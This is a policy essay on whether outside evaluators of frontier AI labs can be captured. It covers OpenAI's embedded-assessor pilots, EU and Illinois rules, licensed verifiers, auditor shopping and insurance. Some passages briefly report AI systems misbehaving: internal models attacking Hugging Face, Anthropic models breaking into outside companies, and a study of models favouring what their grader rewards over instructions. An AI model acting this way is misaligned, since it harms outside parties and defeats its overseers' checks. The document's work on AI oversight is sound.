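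Requiring confirmation is reasonable because employees can be wrong or may have incomplete information, and an assessor who published their remarks unchecked could mislead the public. A formal statement also makes the company accountable for what it says.

OpenAI decides whether to confirm damaging facts about itself. How much readers can learn from a refusal depends on how often OpenAI also refuses to confirm harmless facts. Suppose Apollo asks for 20 attestations, ten about damaging facts and ten about harmless ones. If OpenAI declines eight of the damaging ones and two of the harmless ones, the odds are 4 to 1 that a refusal concerns a damaging fact. If it declines six of the harmless ones instead of two, perhaps out of general caution, the odds fall to 4 to 3. A company that refuses often can therefore hide bad news without lying or breaking its agreement.

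### Whether OpenAI can veto a finding

OpenAI's earlier contracts come closer to giving it a veto over assessors' findings than the new ones do. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (OpenAI, 2025) includes excerpts from its earlier agreements with outside testers. These required testers to submit their work for "review and approval in writing" before publishing it, and treated their results and even the contract terms as confidential. A tester who found a serious problem could therefore have been unable to publish either the problem or the terms that kept it confidential.

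Apollo says the new terms let OpenAI ask it to redact confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but "not simply because a finding is unfavorable." Apollo can also explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right to discuss the limits of its work "meta-transparency" and describes it as essential to the pilot.

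This is a real improvement, but whether OpenAI has broken the ban on redacting findings for being unfavorable depends on its motive. Evidence of a serious failure inside a company will often include confidential details, so OpenAI may have a legitimate reason to remove a passage that also embarrasses it. Apollo's right to tell readers that a redaction has weakened the evidence is the better protection.

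Transluce keeps editorial control of its report, but its agreement sets a stricter limit by barring it from publishing any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This gives OpenAI something close to a veto over what the public learns about those models, though the board committee will still see the findings. The restriction covers some of the models outsiders most need to know about, since internal models carried out the attack on Hugging Face.

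### How the terms compare with Altman's pledge

Transluce wrote that its access was "not comparable" to that of an employee. An employee would miss a lot of what was going on if their colleagues all needed approval before speaking to them. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes similar criticism from Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale. Von Arx said that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where staff discuss their work.

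OpenAI replied that no standards yet existed for embedded evaluations and that it expected to deepen these relationships over time. It also said assessors could ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. The company presented the program as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord, but Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI did not mention Altman's earlier and much stronger promise.

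Proposed standards existed by then, although none was binding. On September 18, more than 100 researchers and leaders of organizations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter to frontier AI companies. OpenAI's terms meet only some of the letter's five conditions.

| The Forum's minimum condition | OpenAI's terms |
|---|---|
| Evaluators are independent, keep editorial control and have no other significant business with the company | Largely met for Transluce, which takes no payment; doubtful for Goodfire |
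| The company embeds several organizations with different expertise | Partly met: four organizations, but all work on alignment and safeguards |
| Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms, subject to narrow and temporary redactions | Partly met: they can describe their limits, but Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |
| The company can't retaliate over unflattering findings, and funding is secure | Partly met: Transluce doesn't need OpenAI's money, but does need OpenAI to invite it back |
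| Access matches that of highly privileged employees, including private conversations with staff | Not met |

The fourth condition is the most relevant to capture. Transluce and OpenAI intend to carry out a more complete assessment in early 2027, with broader access, but have not settled the details. Transluce could therefore lose this assessment if its first report angers OpenAI. The planned assessment increases *V*, the value of future access, in the formula for the expected loss from a harsh report, *qdV*/(1 − *d*).

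Transluce's chief executive, chief scientist and head of governance signed the Forum's letter in a personal capacity, as did a member of METR's policy staff. Two months later, their organizations accepted terms below the letter's minimum for credibility. Apollo also accepted the terms, although it said they did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation.

Apollo and Transluce's willingness to accept poor terms could be an early sign of capture, since an evaluator that wants access badly enough may keep lowering its standards to get it. But refusing would have left the public with even less information, and no law required OpenAI to offer better terms. Both also told the public what was wrong with the arrangement, which makes their acceptance much less worrying.

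### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

Three OpenAI safety employees had lost their jobs by early October, before the company announced the pilots. They were accused of sharing confidential information with METR. The three said afterward that they were worried OpenAI was backing away from its promise of embedded evaluators.

NPR reported that one of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for the two outside groups that investigated the Hugging Face attack. After the November announcement, Korbak wrote that Altman's pledge had been "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to "quietly walk back." He argued that embedded auditing would work only if the auditors had the same access as employees, rather than being hired for a specific job.

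Both accounts could be true, since an employee could break a confidentiality rule at a company that was also retreating from its promise. The accusation is serious if the information was outside what OpenAI had agreed to show METR, because a developer can't let each employee decide which secrets to share. But passing information to evaluators was part of the job for a contact such as Korbak, so whether a disclosure was a leak depended on the limits OpenAI had set. Evaluators with the access Altman promised would already have been entitled to see much more.

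Whatever the three did, their dismissal could make other employees more cautious about talking to assessors. The rule on unapproved contacts adds to this risk, since employees can't expect to discuss a concern with Apollo without OpenAI's knowledge. The rule is less harsh than the Japanese officials' exposure of a whistleblower to TEPCO, because it applies openly and in advance, but it may also discourage potential whistleblowers.

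### Goodfire's different role

Goodfire specializes in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works. Its researchers will use Goodfire's software to help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. OpenAI says the work is mainly for its own researchers, who will use it to make safety improvements, although Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns.

Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work. It can be just as useful for safety, since a flaw that Goodfire finds during training may be easier to fix than one reported months later. But an organization that helps build a system is poorly placed to judge it independently. If Goodfire's advice shaped a training run, criticizing that run would partly mean criticizing its own work.

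According to Mowshowitz, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned the idea down because it thought it could be more valuable on its own. The refusal is some evidence that Goodfire is independent of OpenAI. But Goodfire's owners now know how much a good relationship with OpenAI might be worth if they later decide to sell. It makes more sense to regard Goodfire as a technical adviser to OpenAI than as a check on it.

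### Access is not evidence

An evaluator can work inside a company and still learn too little to reach a conclusion. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* reports that they couldn't query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. The incident was also so large that they had to rely on AI agents for much of the analysis, and the agents were often unreliable.

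Researchers at Nightingale think the same could happen to Apollo, whose limited access may prevent it from reaching a definitive result, EconoTimes reported. Before signing its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that embedding "may not amount to much" if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on a company's decisions.

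An inconclusive assessment may still benefit the developer. OpenAI could truthfully say that outside experts spent months in its offices, and many people would be reassured even if the experts had seen too little to judge. The public might then be worse informed than if no assessment had taken place, unless the assessors made the limits of their assessment as prominent as their findings.

Longer assessments with fewer restrictions would reduce this problem. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and access to whatever evaluators request unless the developer gives a specific reason to refuse. OpenAI's agreement with Apollo instead runs for four months, and its agreement with Transluce runs for six weeks. But longer assessments also mean more daily contact with a company's staff, which worried Kwak in banking.

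Small assessments can still produce good evidence if the question is narrow enough. Transluce could discover that a particular test fails to detect deception without seeing everything at OpenAI. That finding would be valuable even though it would not show whether OpenAI's models are safe.

Leaving Goodfire aside, the arrangement compares with the six conditions as follows.

| Condition | Grade | Main evidence |
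|---|---|---|
| Access and data | Present | OpenAI decides what assessors see and can refuse requests for more |
| Staff | Partly present | Some of METR's staff came from developers, including OpenAI; the rules include cooling-off periods |
| Expertise | Partly present | Assessors bring their own methods but depend on OpenAI's records and explanations |
| Home | Absent at METR and Transluce | Both are nonprofits outside the industry |
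| Cooperation | Present | OpenAI chose the assessors, and no law required it to admit them |
| Worldview | Partly present | Apollo has done joint research with OpenAI but criticizes it in public |

Scientists from Apollo and OpenAI have worked together on the problems Apollo is now assessing, which is a reason to watch for cultural capture. But some of their joint research produced awkward results for OpenAI. One study found that as reinforcement learning went on, models could increasingly favor behavior they predicted their grader would reward over users' instructions or the stated preferences of OpenAI's leaders. Apollo has also complained publicly about its access while its pilot is still underway and OpenAI can decide how much more to show it.

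## Laws that would make outside evaluation compulsory

Apollo could complain about its access to OpenAI but could not demand more, because no law required OpenAI to grant any. New laws in Europe and Illinois remove that choice, and bills in the US Congress would do so nationally. A legal duty to accept evaluation can remove two of the six conditions for capture: voluntary cooperation and dependence on the developer for access. It does much less about the evaluator's staff, expertise, home and worldview. The law removes the first two conditions only in part if the developer still chooses and pays its evaluator.

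### The European AI Office

The European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission authority over companies that provide general-purpose AI models, and the Commission exercises it through its AI Office. The companies' duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, lists the main powers that took effect on August 2, 2026:

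- Article 91 lets the office demand documents and information.
- Article 92 lets it evaluate a model and require access for that purpose.
- Article 93 lets it order a company to correct a problem.
- Article 101 lets it impose fines.

According to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, the Commission can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, and can restrict a model's access to the European market. A company doesn't need the office's permission to release a model, but the office can act on what it finds, which none of the British or American evaluators can do. It runs its evaluations itself or appoints outside experts, who must be independent of AI providers.

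The office first used its new powers on August 24, when it sent formal requests for information to model providers. Those whose models pose "systemic risk," the act's term for dangers from the most capable models, received extra questions, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, who wrote it and is a lawyer for such providers, described the office's approach before August as "very cooperative." By early December the office did not appear to have fined a company or forced one to open a model for evaluation. It has therefore done too little to show whether it is captured.

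The office has also opened channels for public complaints, whistleblower reports, and grievances from companies that build on other companies' models. These could make it less dependent on what developers choose to tell it. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack on Hugging Face from a company's blog post, 高 reported. A confidential channel might have brought the news sooner if the office had protected its informants better than Japanese officials protected Kei Sugaoka.

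The AI Office's weakest point is probably its size. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the office's evaluation unit had 36 staff just before its powers took effect. The UK institute, which has no power to compel anyone, has more than 100 technical staff. Adan and colleagues also found that in joint testing by several governments' institutes, the AI Office ran tests that others had designed. The office may be able to design its own, but if it relies on other people's tests, it may miss the dangers they leave out.

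The office belongs to DG CONNECT, the Commission department for digital policy, which also promotes AI in Europe. Some of the office's own units support research and innovation while others enforce the act. Japan's METI had a similar mix of duties, but the power companies it was protecting were Japanese, and most frontier developers are American. A department that wants European AI to succeed has less reason to be lenient with OpenAI than with a European developer such as Mistral.

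### What Illinois will require from 2028

Illinois is the first American state to require outside audits of frontier developers. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, or SB 315, passed the House 110–0 and the Senate 52–5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), and became law in July 2026. The audit requirement applies to "large frontier developers," a category with a revenue threshold of $500 million, according to Latham & Watkins. From January 1, 2028, each must hire an auditor every year. A developer that qualifies later has 90 days before the requirement takes effect.

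The developer chooses the auditor and pays for the audit. It must hand over everything the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of the documents it publishes, according to Wilson Sonsini. METR had to negotiate with Anthropic for that kind of access, and Anthropic could have refused.

The act also requires auditors to have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models and to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices," according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* adds that neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and that the auditor's pay cannot depend on the results.

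These rules leave three weaknesses. The first is that developers partly set the terms of their own audits. DLA Piper (2026) describes an audit of whether the developer complied with the part of the act on safety frameworks, and each developer writes its own framework. The act says which subjects a framework must cover, but a developer that makes modest promises and keeps them will find the audit easier than one that makes ambitious ones. There are also no accepted standards yet for auditing a frontier developer, so auditors will have to settle many of them as they go.

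The public will also learn less than it could. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* explains that the developer must publish a "high-level summary" of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. METR, by contrast, writes and publishes its own reviews of Anthropic, though Anthropic can redact them.

Finally, the penalties are small. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the act, and the maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins. For a developer with annual revenue of $10 billion, the European maximum would be $300 million, a hundred times the Illinois maximum for later violations. A bad audit doesn't by itself stop a release in Illinois either.

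Developers had some influence over these terms. Rewind 93.5, a local radio station, reported that late amendments clarified the auditor's qualifications, the content of the audit and the protection of trade secrets. The amendments responded to concerns from several parties, including Republican senators, the state's emergency management agency and Anthropic. Although lawmakers normally consult the companies they regulate, and nothing in the station's report suggests that Anthropic weakened the audit, a company that helps to define an audit has less need to influence the auditor later.

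According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Anthropic also offered Congress a draft bill under which the government would act only if an evaluation found an "imminent catastrophic risk." The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of control over a model, and be capable of killing at least 50 people or causing $1 billion in damage. METR's finding in May that Anthropic had failed to support one of its safety conclusions would fall far short of that. An independent evaluator can't correct this kind of agenda-setting, because the law would already limit which findings the government acts on.

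The European and Illinois laws compare as follows on the six conditions. Some of the Illinois grades must wait until developers have hired auditors.

| Condition | European AI Office | Illinois auditors, from 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Access and data | Absent: the office can demand documents and model access | Partly present: the law secures access, but only for the auditor the developer hires |
| Staff | Partly present: EU rules let the Commission restrict related jobs for two years after an official leaves | Depends on the auditor |
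| Expertise | Partly present: a small unit that has relied on others' tests | Partly present: the law requires technical expertise, but few people outside the industry have it |
| Home | Present: its department also promotes AI | Depends on the auditor, though the law bars financial interests in the developer |
| Cooperation | Absent: the developer can't refuse or choose its evaluator | Partly present: the audit is compulsory, but the developer picks who does it |
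| Worldview | Partly present: cooperative at first, with formal demands since August | Depends on the auditor |

The European worldview grade is little more than a guess after four months of enforcement.

### Verifiers with a government license

Other American laws and bills rely on independent verification organizations (IVOs), private evaluators that a government licenses or designates to check AI systems. California's SB 813, enacted in September 2026, lets a state agency designate organizations that show "expertise, independence, and documented methods" for evaluating AI. *Key Institutional Considerations* points out that the law doesn't require any developer to use them. A companion law, AB 1405, makes AI auditors register with the state by 2029.

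A developer in California can therefore avoid evaluation, or agree with an IVO on what the IVO may see. Designation may help customers and insurers tell a serious evaluator from a poor one, but cooperation remains voluntary. Connecticut gives companies an incentive to be evaluated but doesn't require it. Its pilot program will approve up to five IVOs, and a company that passes their checks can use the result as supporting evidence if someone sues it.

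Two federal proposals would require the largest AI developers to be assessed by independent verification organizations (IVOs). The FRONTIER AI Act, a bipartisan House bill introduced in July 2026, would require an assessment every six months by an IVO licensed by the Commerce Department. The IVOs would audit developers' management of catastrophic risks and report to federal officials. The bill grew out of a June discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, under which Commerce's own AI testing center would have issued the licenses.

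The draft would also have protected IVOs from lawsuits except over willful misconduct. That could encourage honesty, since a developer couldn't deter a harsh report by threatening to sue. But it would also protect an IVO that carelessly passed a dangerous model, removing one of the few penalties for leniency. The draft would have overridden some state AI laws as well, so a weak federal system could replace stronger state rules.

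| Question | EU AI Act | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | FRONTIER AI Act (bill) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must developers take part? | Yes, if the office decides to evaluate | Yes, every year | No | Yes, every six months |
| Who picks the evaluator? | The Commission | The developer | The developer | The developer, among licensed IVOs |
| Who pays? | The public | The developer | The developer | The developer |
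| Who decides who is qualified? | The Commission | The developer, within the law's requirements | A state agency | The Commerce Department |
| What can follow a bad finding? | Orders to correct the problem, limits on sale, large fines | A published summary and fines of up to $3 million | No compulsory audit to fail | A report to federal officials |

Federal licensing would also give the White House a new way to control evaluators. Officials there have already stopped the testing center's public reports. If Commerce can grant and withdraw licenses, an IVO that criticizes a company the president favors, or clears one he dislikes, might worry about keeping its license as well as pleasing its client.

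### How hiring your own auditor rewards leniency

Banks once hired credit rating agencies in much the way that developers would hire auditors in Illinois. *Key Institutional Considerations* uses the agencies' failure before the 2008 financial crisis as a warning. It worked roughly like this:

1. A bank bundled home loans, many of them risky, into a security. It wanted the top rating, AAA, because investors relied on the label when deciding what to buy.
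2. The bank paid an agency to rate the security. If the agency would not give it AAA, the bank could go to another.
3. A strict agency therefore lost fees to a more generous competitor. Every agency had a reason to be lenient, even if no bank asked it to be.
4. Investors saw the rating the bank had accepted, but not the stricter opinions it had avoided.
5. When the housing market collapsed, the securities lost their value and the agencies cut their ratings, too late to help the investors who had trusted them.

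The US government had designated these agencies, much as California will designate IVOs. A license can keep out incompetent evaluators, but the rest still need to please the same people.

Letting developers shop for an auditor can mislead the public even if every auditor is honest. As a hypothetical example, suppose a developer deserves to fail, and each of five auditors has a 20 percent chance of passing it by mistake. If an official assigns one at random, the chance of a wrong pass is 20 percent. If the developer can sound out all five and hire the most favorable, the chance that at least one would pass it is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 percent, assuming their mistakes are independent.

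The prospect of repeat business also gives auditors a reason to actually be lenient. The Illinois rule on payment stops a developer from offering a bonus for a favorable report, but the developer can still hire someone else the following year. *Public vs Private Bodies*, a 2024 comparison of audits in nine high-risk industries by Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, describes auditors chosen by the company they audit as "lenient for re-selection." An auditor appointed by a public body has a reason to do good work instead, because that will get it reappointed.

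The European AI Office can publish a harsh report without risking its access, because a developer can't replace it. In Illinois, only the auditor under contract has a right of access, so a harsh report can still lose an auditor future work. That loss could be serious because there are so few frontier developers. A large accounting firm has thousands of clients and can survive losing one, but a specialist in frontier AI may have only a handful of possible clients.

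Concern for their reputations may restrain auditors, but it did not restrain the credit rating agencies, which collected their fees years before their mistakes became visible.

### A simulation of an evaluator that sells its services

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested a related problem in a simulated market with six AI companies, consumers, investors, news media, a regulator and an evaluator that published benchmark scores. Each simulation ran for 40 monthly rounds. Fixed rules made the strategic decisions in one version, and language models made most of them in another.

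The researchers compared ordinary runs with runs in which the evaluator had become a business. In the business runs, AI companies could pay to submit a model several times in a round and keep its best score. Those that paid also got early information about how the evaluator would score new benchmarks. Some had a rich parent company to cover the fees.

In both pairs of runs with language models, paying for evaluation slightly widened the gap between a model's published score and how well it served its users. One company gained about eight percentage points of market share on average, while the share of its budget spent on safety fell by about two points. The researchers attribute its gain to better use of the extra submissions, not to a better product.

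When evaluations were sold, the market was more concentrated in 30 runs with fixed rules but less concentrated in the two runs with language models, and neither difference was large enough to rule out chance. The researchers also removed the usual delay in reporting scores to show the effect at its most extreme. They present the simulation as a way to generate hypotheses, not to predict what real markets will do.

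The simulation modeled leaderboards, so its bearing on safety audits is limited. The simulated evaluator also never inflated a score to please a customer. Scores rose because companies could try again and knew what to aim for. If a model's measured score varies randomly around its true level, the best of ten attempts will be about 1.5 standard deviations too high on average. Meta did something similar when it privately tested 27 versions of its models on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, before releasing Llama 4. An audit law could prevent this by requiring developers to disclose every audit they begin, including any they abandon.

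### Pooled fees and assigned evaluators

The most direct remedy is to keep the developers' money but take away their choice. *Key Institutional Considerations* proposes a compulsory fund, which would work as follows:

1. Developers pay fees into the fund, on a scale that reflects how much work their models require.
2. Evaluators submit plans for an assessment. An administrator, with no developers or evaluators among its governors, first rejects those that aren't good enough and only then compares prices.
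3. The administrator assigns an evaluator. The developer can object if it can document a conflict of interest or a lack of qualifications, but it can't pick a replacement.
4. The administrator pays when the evaluator completes agreed stages of the work. The evaluator earns nothing extra for a favorable result or for finding more failures.
5. A protected reserve pays for repeat tests, which neither the developer nor the first evaluator can veto.

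The proposal borrows from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the work of American financial auditors and receives compulsory fees from public companies. The board is a precedent for the compulsory funding but not for assigning evaluators, because American companies still choose and pay their own auditors.

Better evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where Esther Duflo and colleagues ran a two-year experiment on pollution audits, published in 2013. Factories normally hired their own auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had others recheck some of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so we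 can't tell whether random assignment alone would have been enough. Pollution is much easier to recheck than a judgment about whether a model might deceive its developer.

A voluntary fund would be weaker than a compulsory one. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions. The trust protects the board from sudden cuts, but the board still relies on Meta to refill it. A compulsory fund would avoid that problem, but developers and politicians would both have a reason to influence the administrator who assigns the evaluations.

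### Rules on shares, jobs and other business

Assigning evaluators doesn't help if they have a personal stake in the result. *Key Institutional Considerations* endorses a rule that would bar people from evaluating a company if they or their close relatives own shares in it. Brundage and colleagues want waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors in either direction. If the rule covered only auditors who leave to join developers, a developer's former employee could audit work they had recently helped with.

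These rules would make qualified evaluators even harder to find, and a two-year wait is a long time in a field where models change every few months. A reasonable compromise would be to bar former employees from evaluating their old company's models but let them evaluate its competitors' models.

Lawmakers could also require evaluators to give up other business with the companies they assess. After accounting scandals, the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 barred financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit, and *Key Institutional Considerations* recommends that IVOs follow the same principle. Under such a rule, Goodfire could not both help OpenAI debug a training run and serve as its official evaluator. Depending on the wording, the rule might also apply to Accenture, which sells services built on Anthropic's models.

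Friendship and shared beliefs are harder to regulate. *Key Institutional Considerations* suggests borrowing a practice from forensic science, where some laboratories slip test cases with known answers into their analysts' ordinary work. An AI regulator could do the same by giving an evaluator a model with a planted flaw. If the evaluator repeatedly missed such flaws, the regulator would know that something was wrong without having to prove whether the cause was bias or incompetence. This would work best for technical tests, because it would be harder to plant a fake weakness in a real company's safety argument without the evaluator noticing that it was planted.

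Someone also has to check the evaluators' finished work. Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an evaluator's accreditation. The government would have to approve the nonprofit's standards.

### Tests that a government should run itself

Stein and colleagues go further and argue that private evaluators shouldn't do some of the work. They scored industries including aviation, nuclear cybersecurity, medical software and corporate accounting on factors such as how much harm an accident could do, how uncertain the risk is and how sensitive the auditor's information is. Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing where these scores were high and where a few companies dominated the market.

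For AI, they recommend dividing the work. Public bodies, or experts they appoint, would run the tests that concern critical dangers and require access to a model's inner workings. Private auditors under public supervision could review company procedures, check most security systems and run standard benchmarks.

This would need many more officials than Europe has. Stein and colleagues estimate that a public body in a large jurisdiction would need hundreds of staff, and that up to a dozen might work on a single threat. At that rate, the AI Office's 36 people could study three threats at once, but nobody would be left to read company documents. The estimate is rough because it scales up from other industries and uses the 2024 size of the American AI industry, which has grown a great deal since.

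The study also describes how industries arrange their audits, but it doesn't measure whether those arrangements work. It assumes that a good system is one that suits the risks of its industry. Japan's nuclear regulator, NISA, shows the risk in this assumption. It was a public body overseeing a highly dangerous industry, and the companies captured it anyway. Public testers don't need to win a developer's next contract, but they protect the public only if they also have their own expertise and work outside the ministry that promotes the industry.

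### Competing verifiers or insurers?

Supporters of IVOs doubt that governments can do this work well. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, support the FRONTIER AI Act because they think it would create a market for expertise outside the developers. Andrew Freedman heads Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes the IVO model, and Gillian Hadfield is an academic who developed the idea of private regulators competing under government license. They expect specialists to build careers in verification and insurers to gain a trusted basis for judging the risks of AI.

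They point out that the public learned of recent accidents only because the companies disclosed them. Anthropic's models broke into three outside companies after a contractor accidentally connected a test environment to the internet, and nobody noticed for months. This is a strong argument for compulsory outside checks, but it supports a public inspector as much as a private one.

The better argument for private verifiers is that governments are often slow and can change direction after an election. Brundage and colleagues also don't want to rely entirely on governments for expertise and speed. The American testing center's experience supports this, since White House officials could silence a government unit more easily than several private organizations. That advantage would shrink if the organizations all needed a license from the same department.

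Freedman and Hadfield also compare IVOs to financial auditors, noting that public companies don't decide whether their own accounts deserve a clean audit. The comparison is less reassuring than they suggest, because those companies choose their own auditors.

The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a legal think tank, makes that objection in AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. It argues that if developers select and pay their verifiers, competition will not produce high standards, because the verifiers will compete to please developers. It proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance instead. An insurer that wrongly judged a developer to be safe would have to pay for the damage, so it would have a financial reason to assess developers accurately.

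Insurance corrects the main fault of the rating agencies, which kept their fees when their ratings proved wrong. A developer could still shop for a lenient insurer, but that insurer would bear the cost of its leniency. In the nuclear industry, a poor grade from the industry's own inspectorate can already raise a plant's premiums.

Insurance works less well for the disasters that worry frontier evaluators most. Suppose a policy covers up to $1 billion and an accident causes $100 billion in damage. The insurer pays $1 billion, the same as it would for an accident a hundredth of the size, so it has no financial reason to care about the difference. Insurers also set prices from past losses, and there have been no AI catastrophes, so they would need someone to examine the models for them.

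The two proposals could therefore work together, with insurers hiring the verifiers. A verifier would then rely for its next contract on an insurer that loses money when a report understates the risk. For losses beyond what any insurer could pay, no insurer would have enough at stake, so a public body would still have to do the testing.
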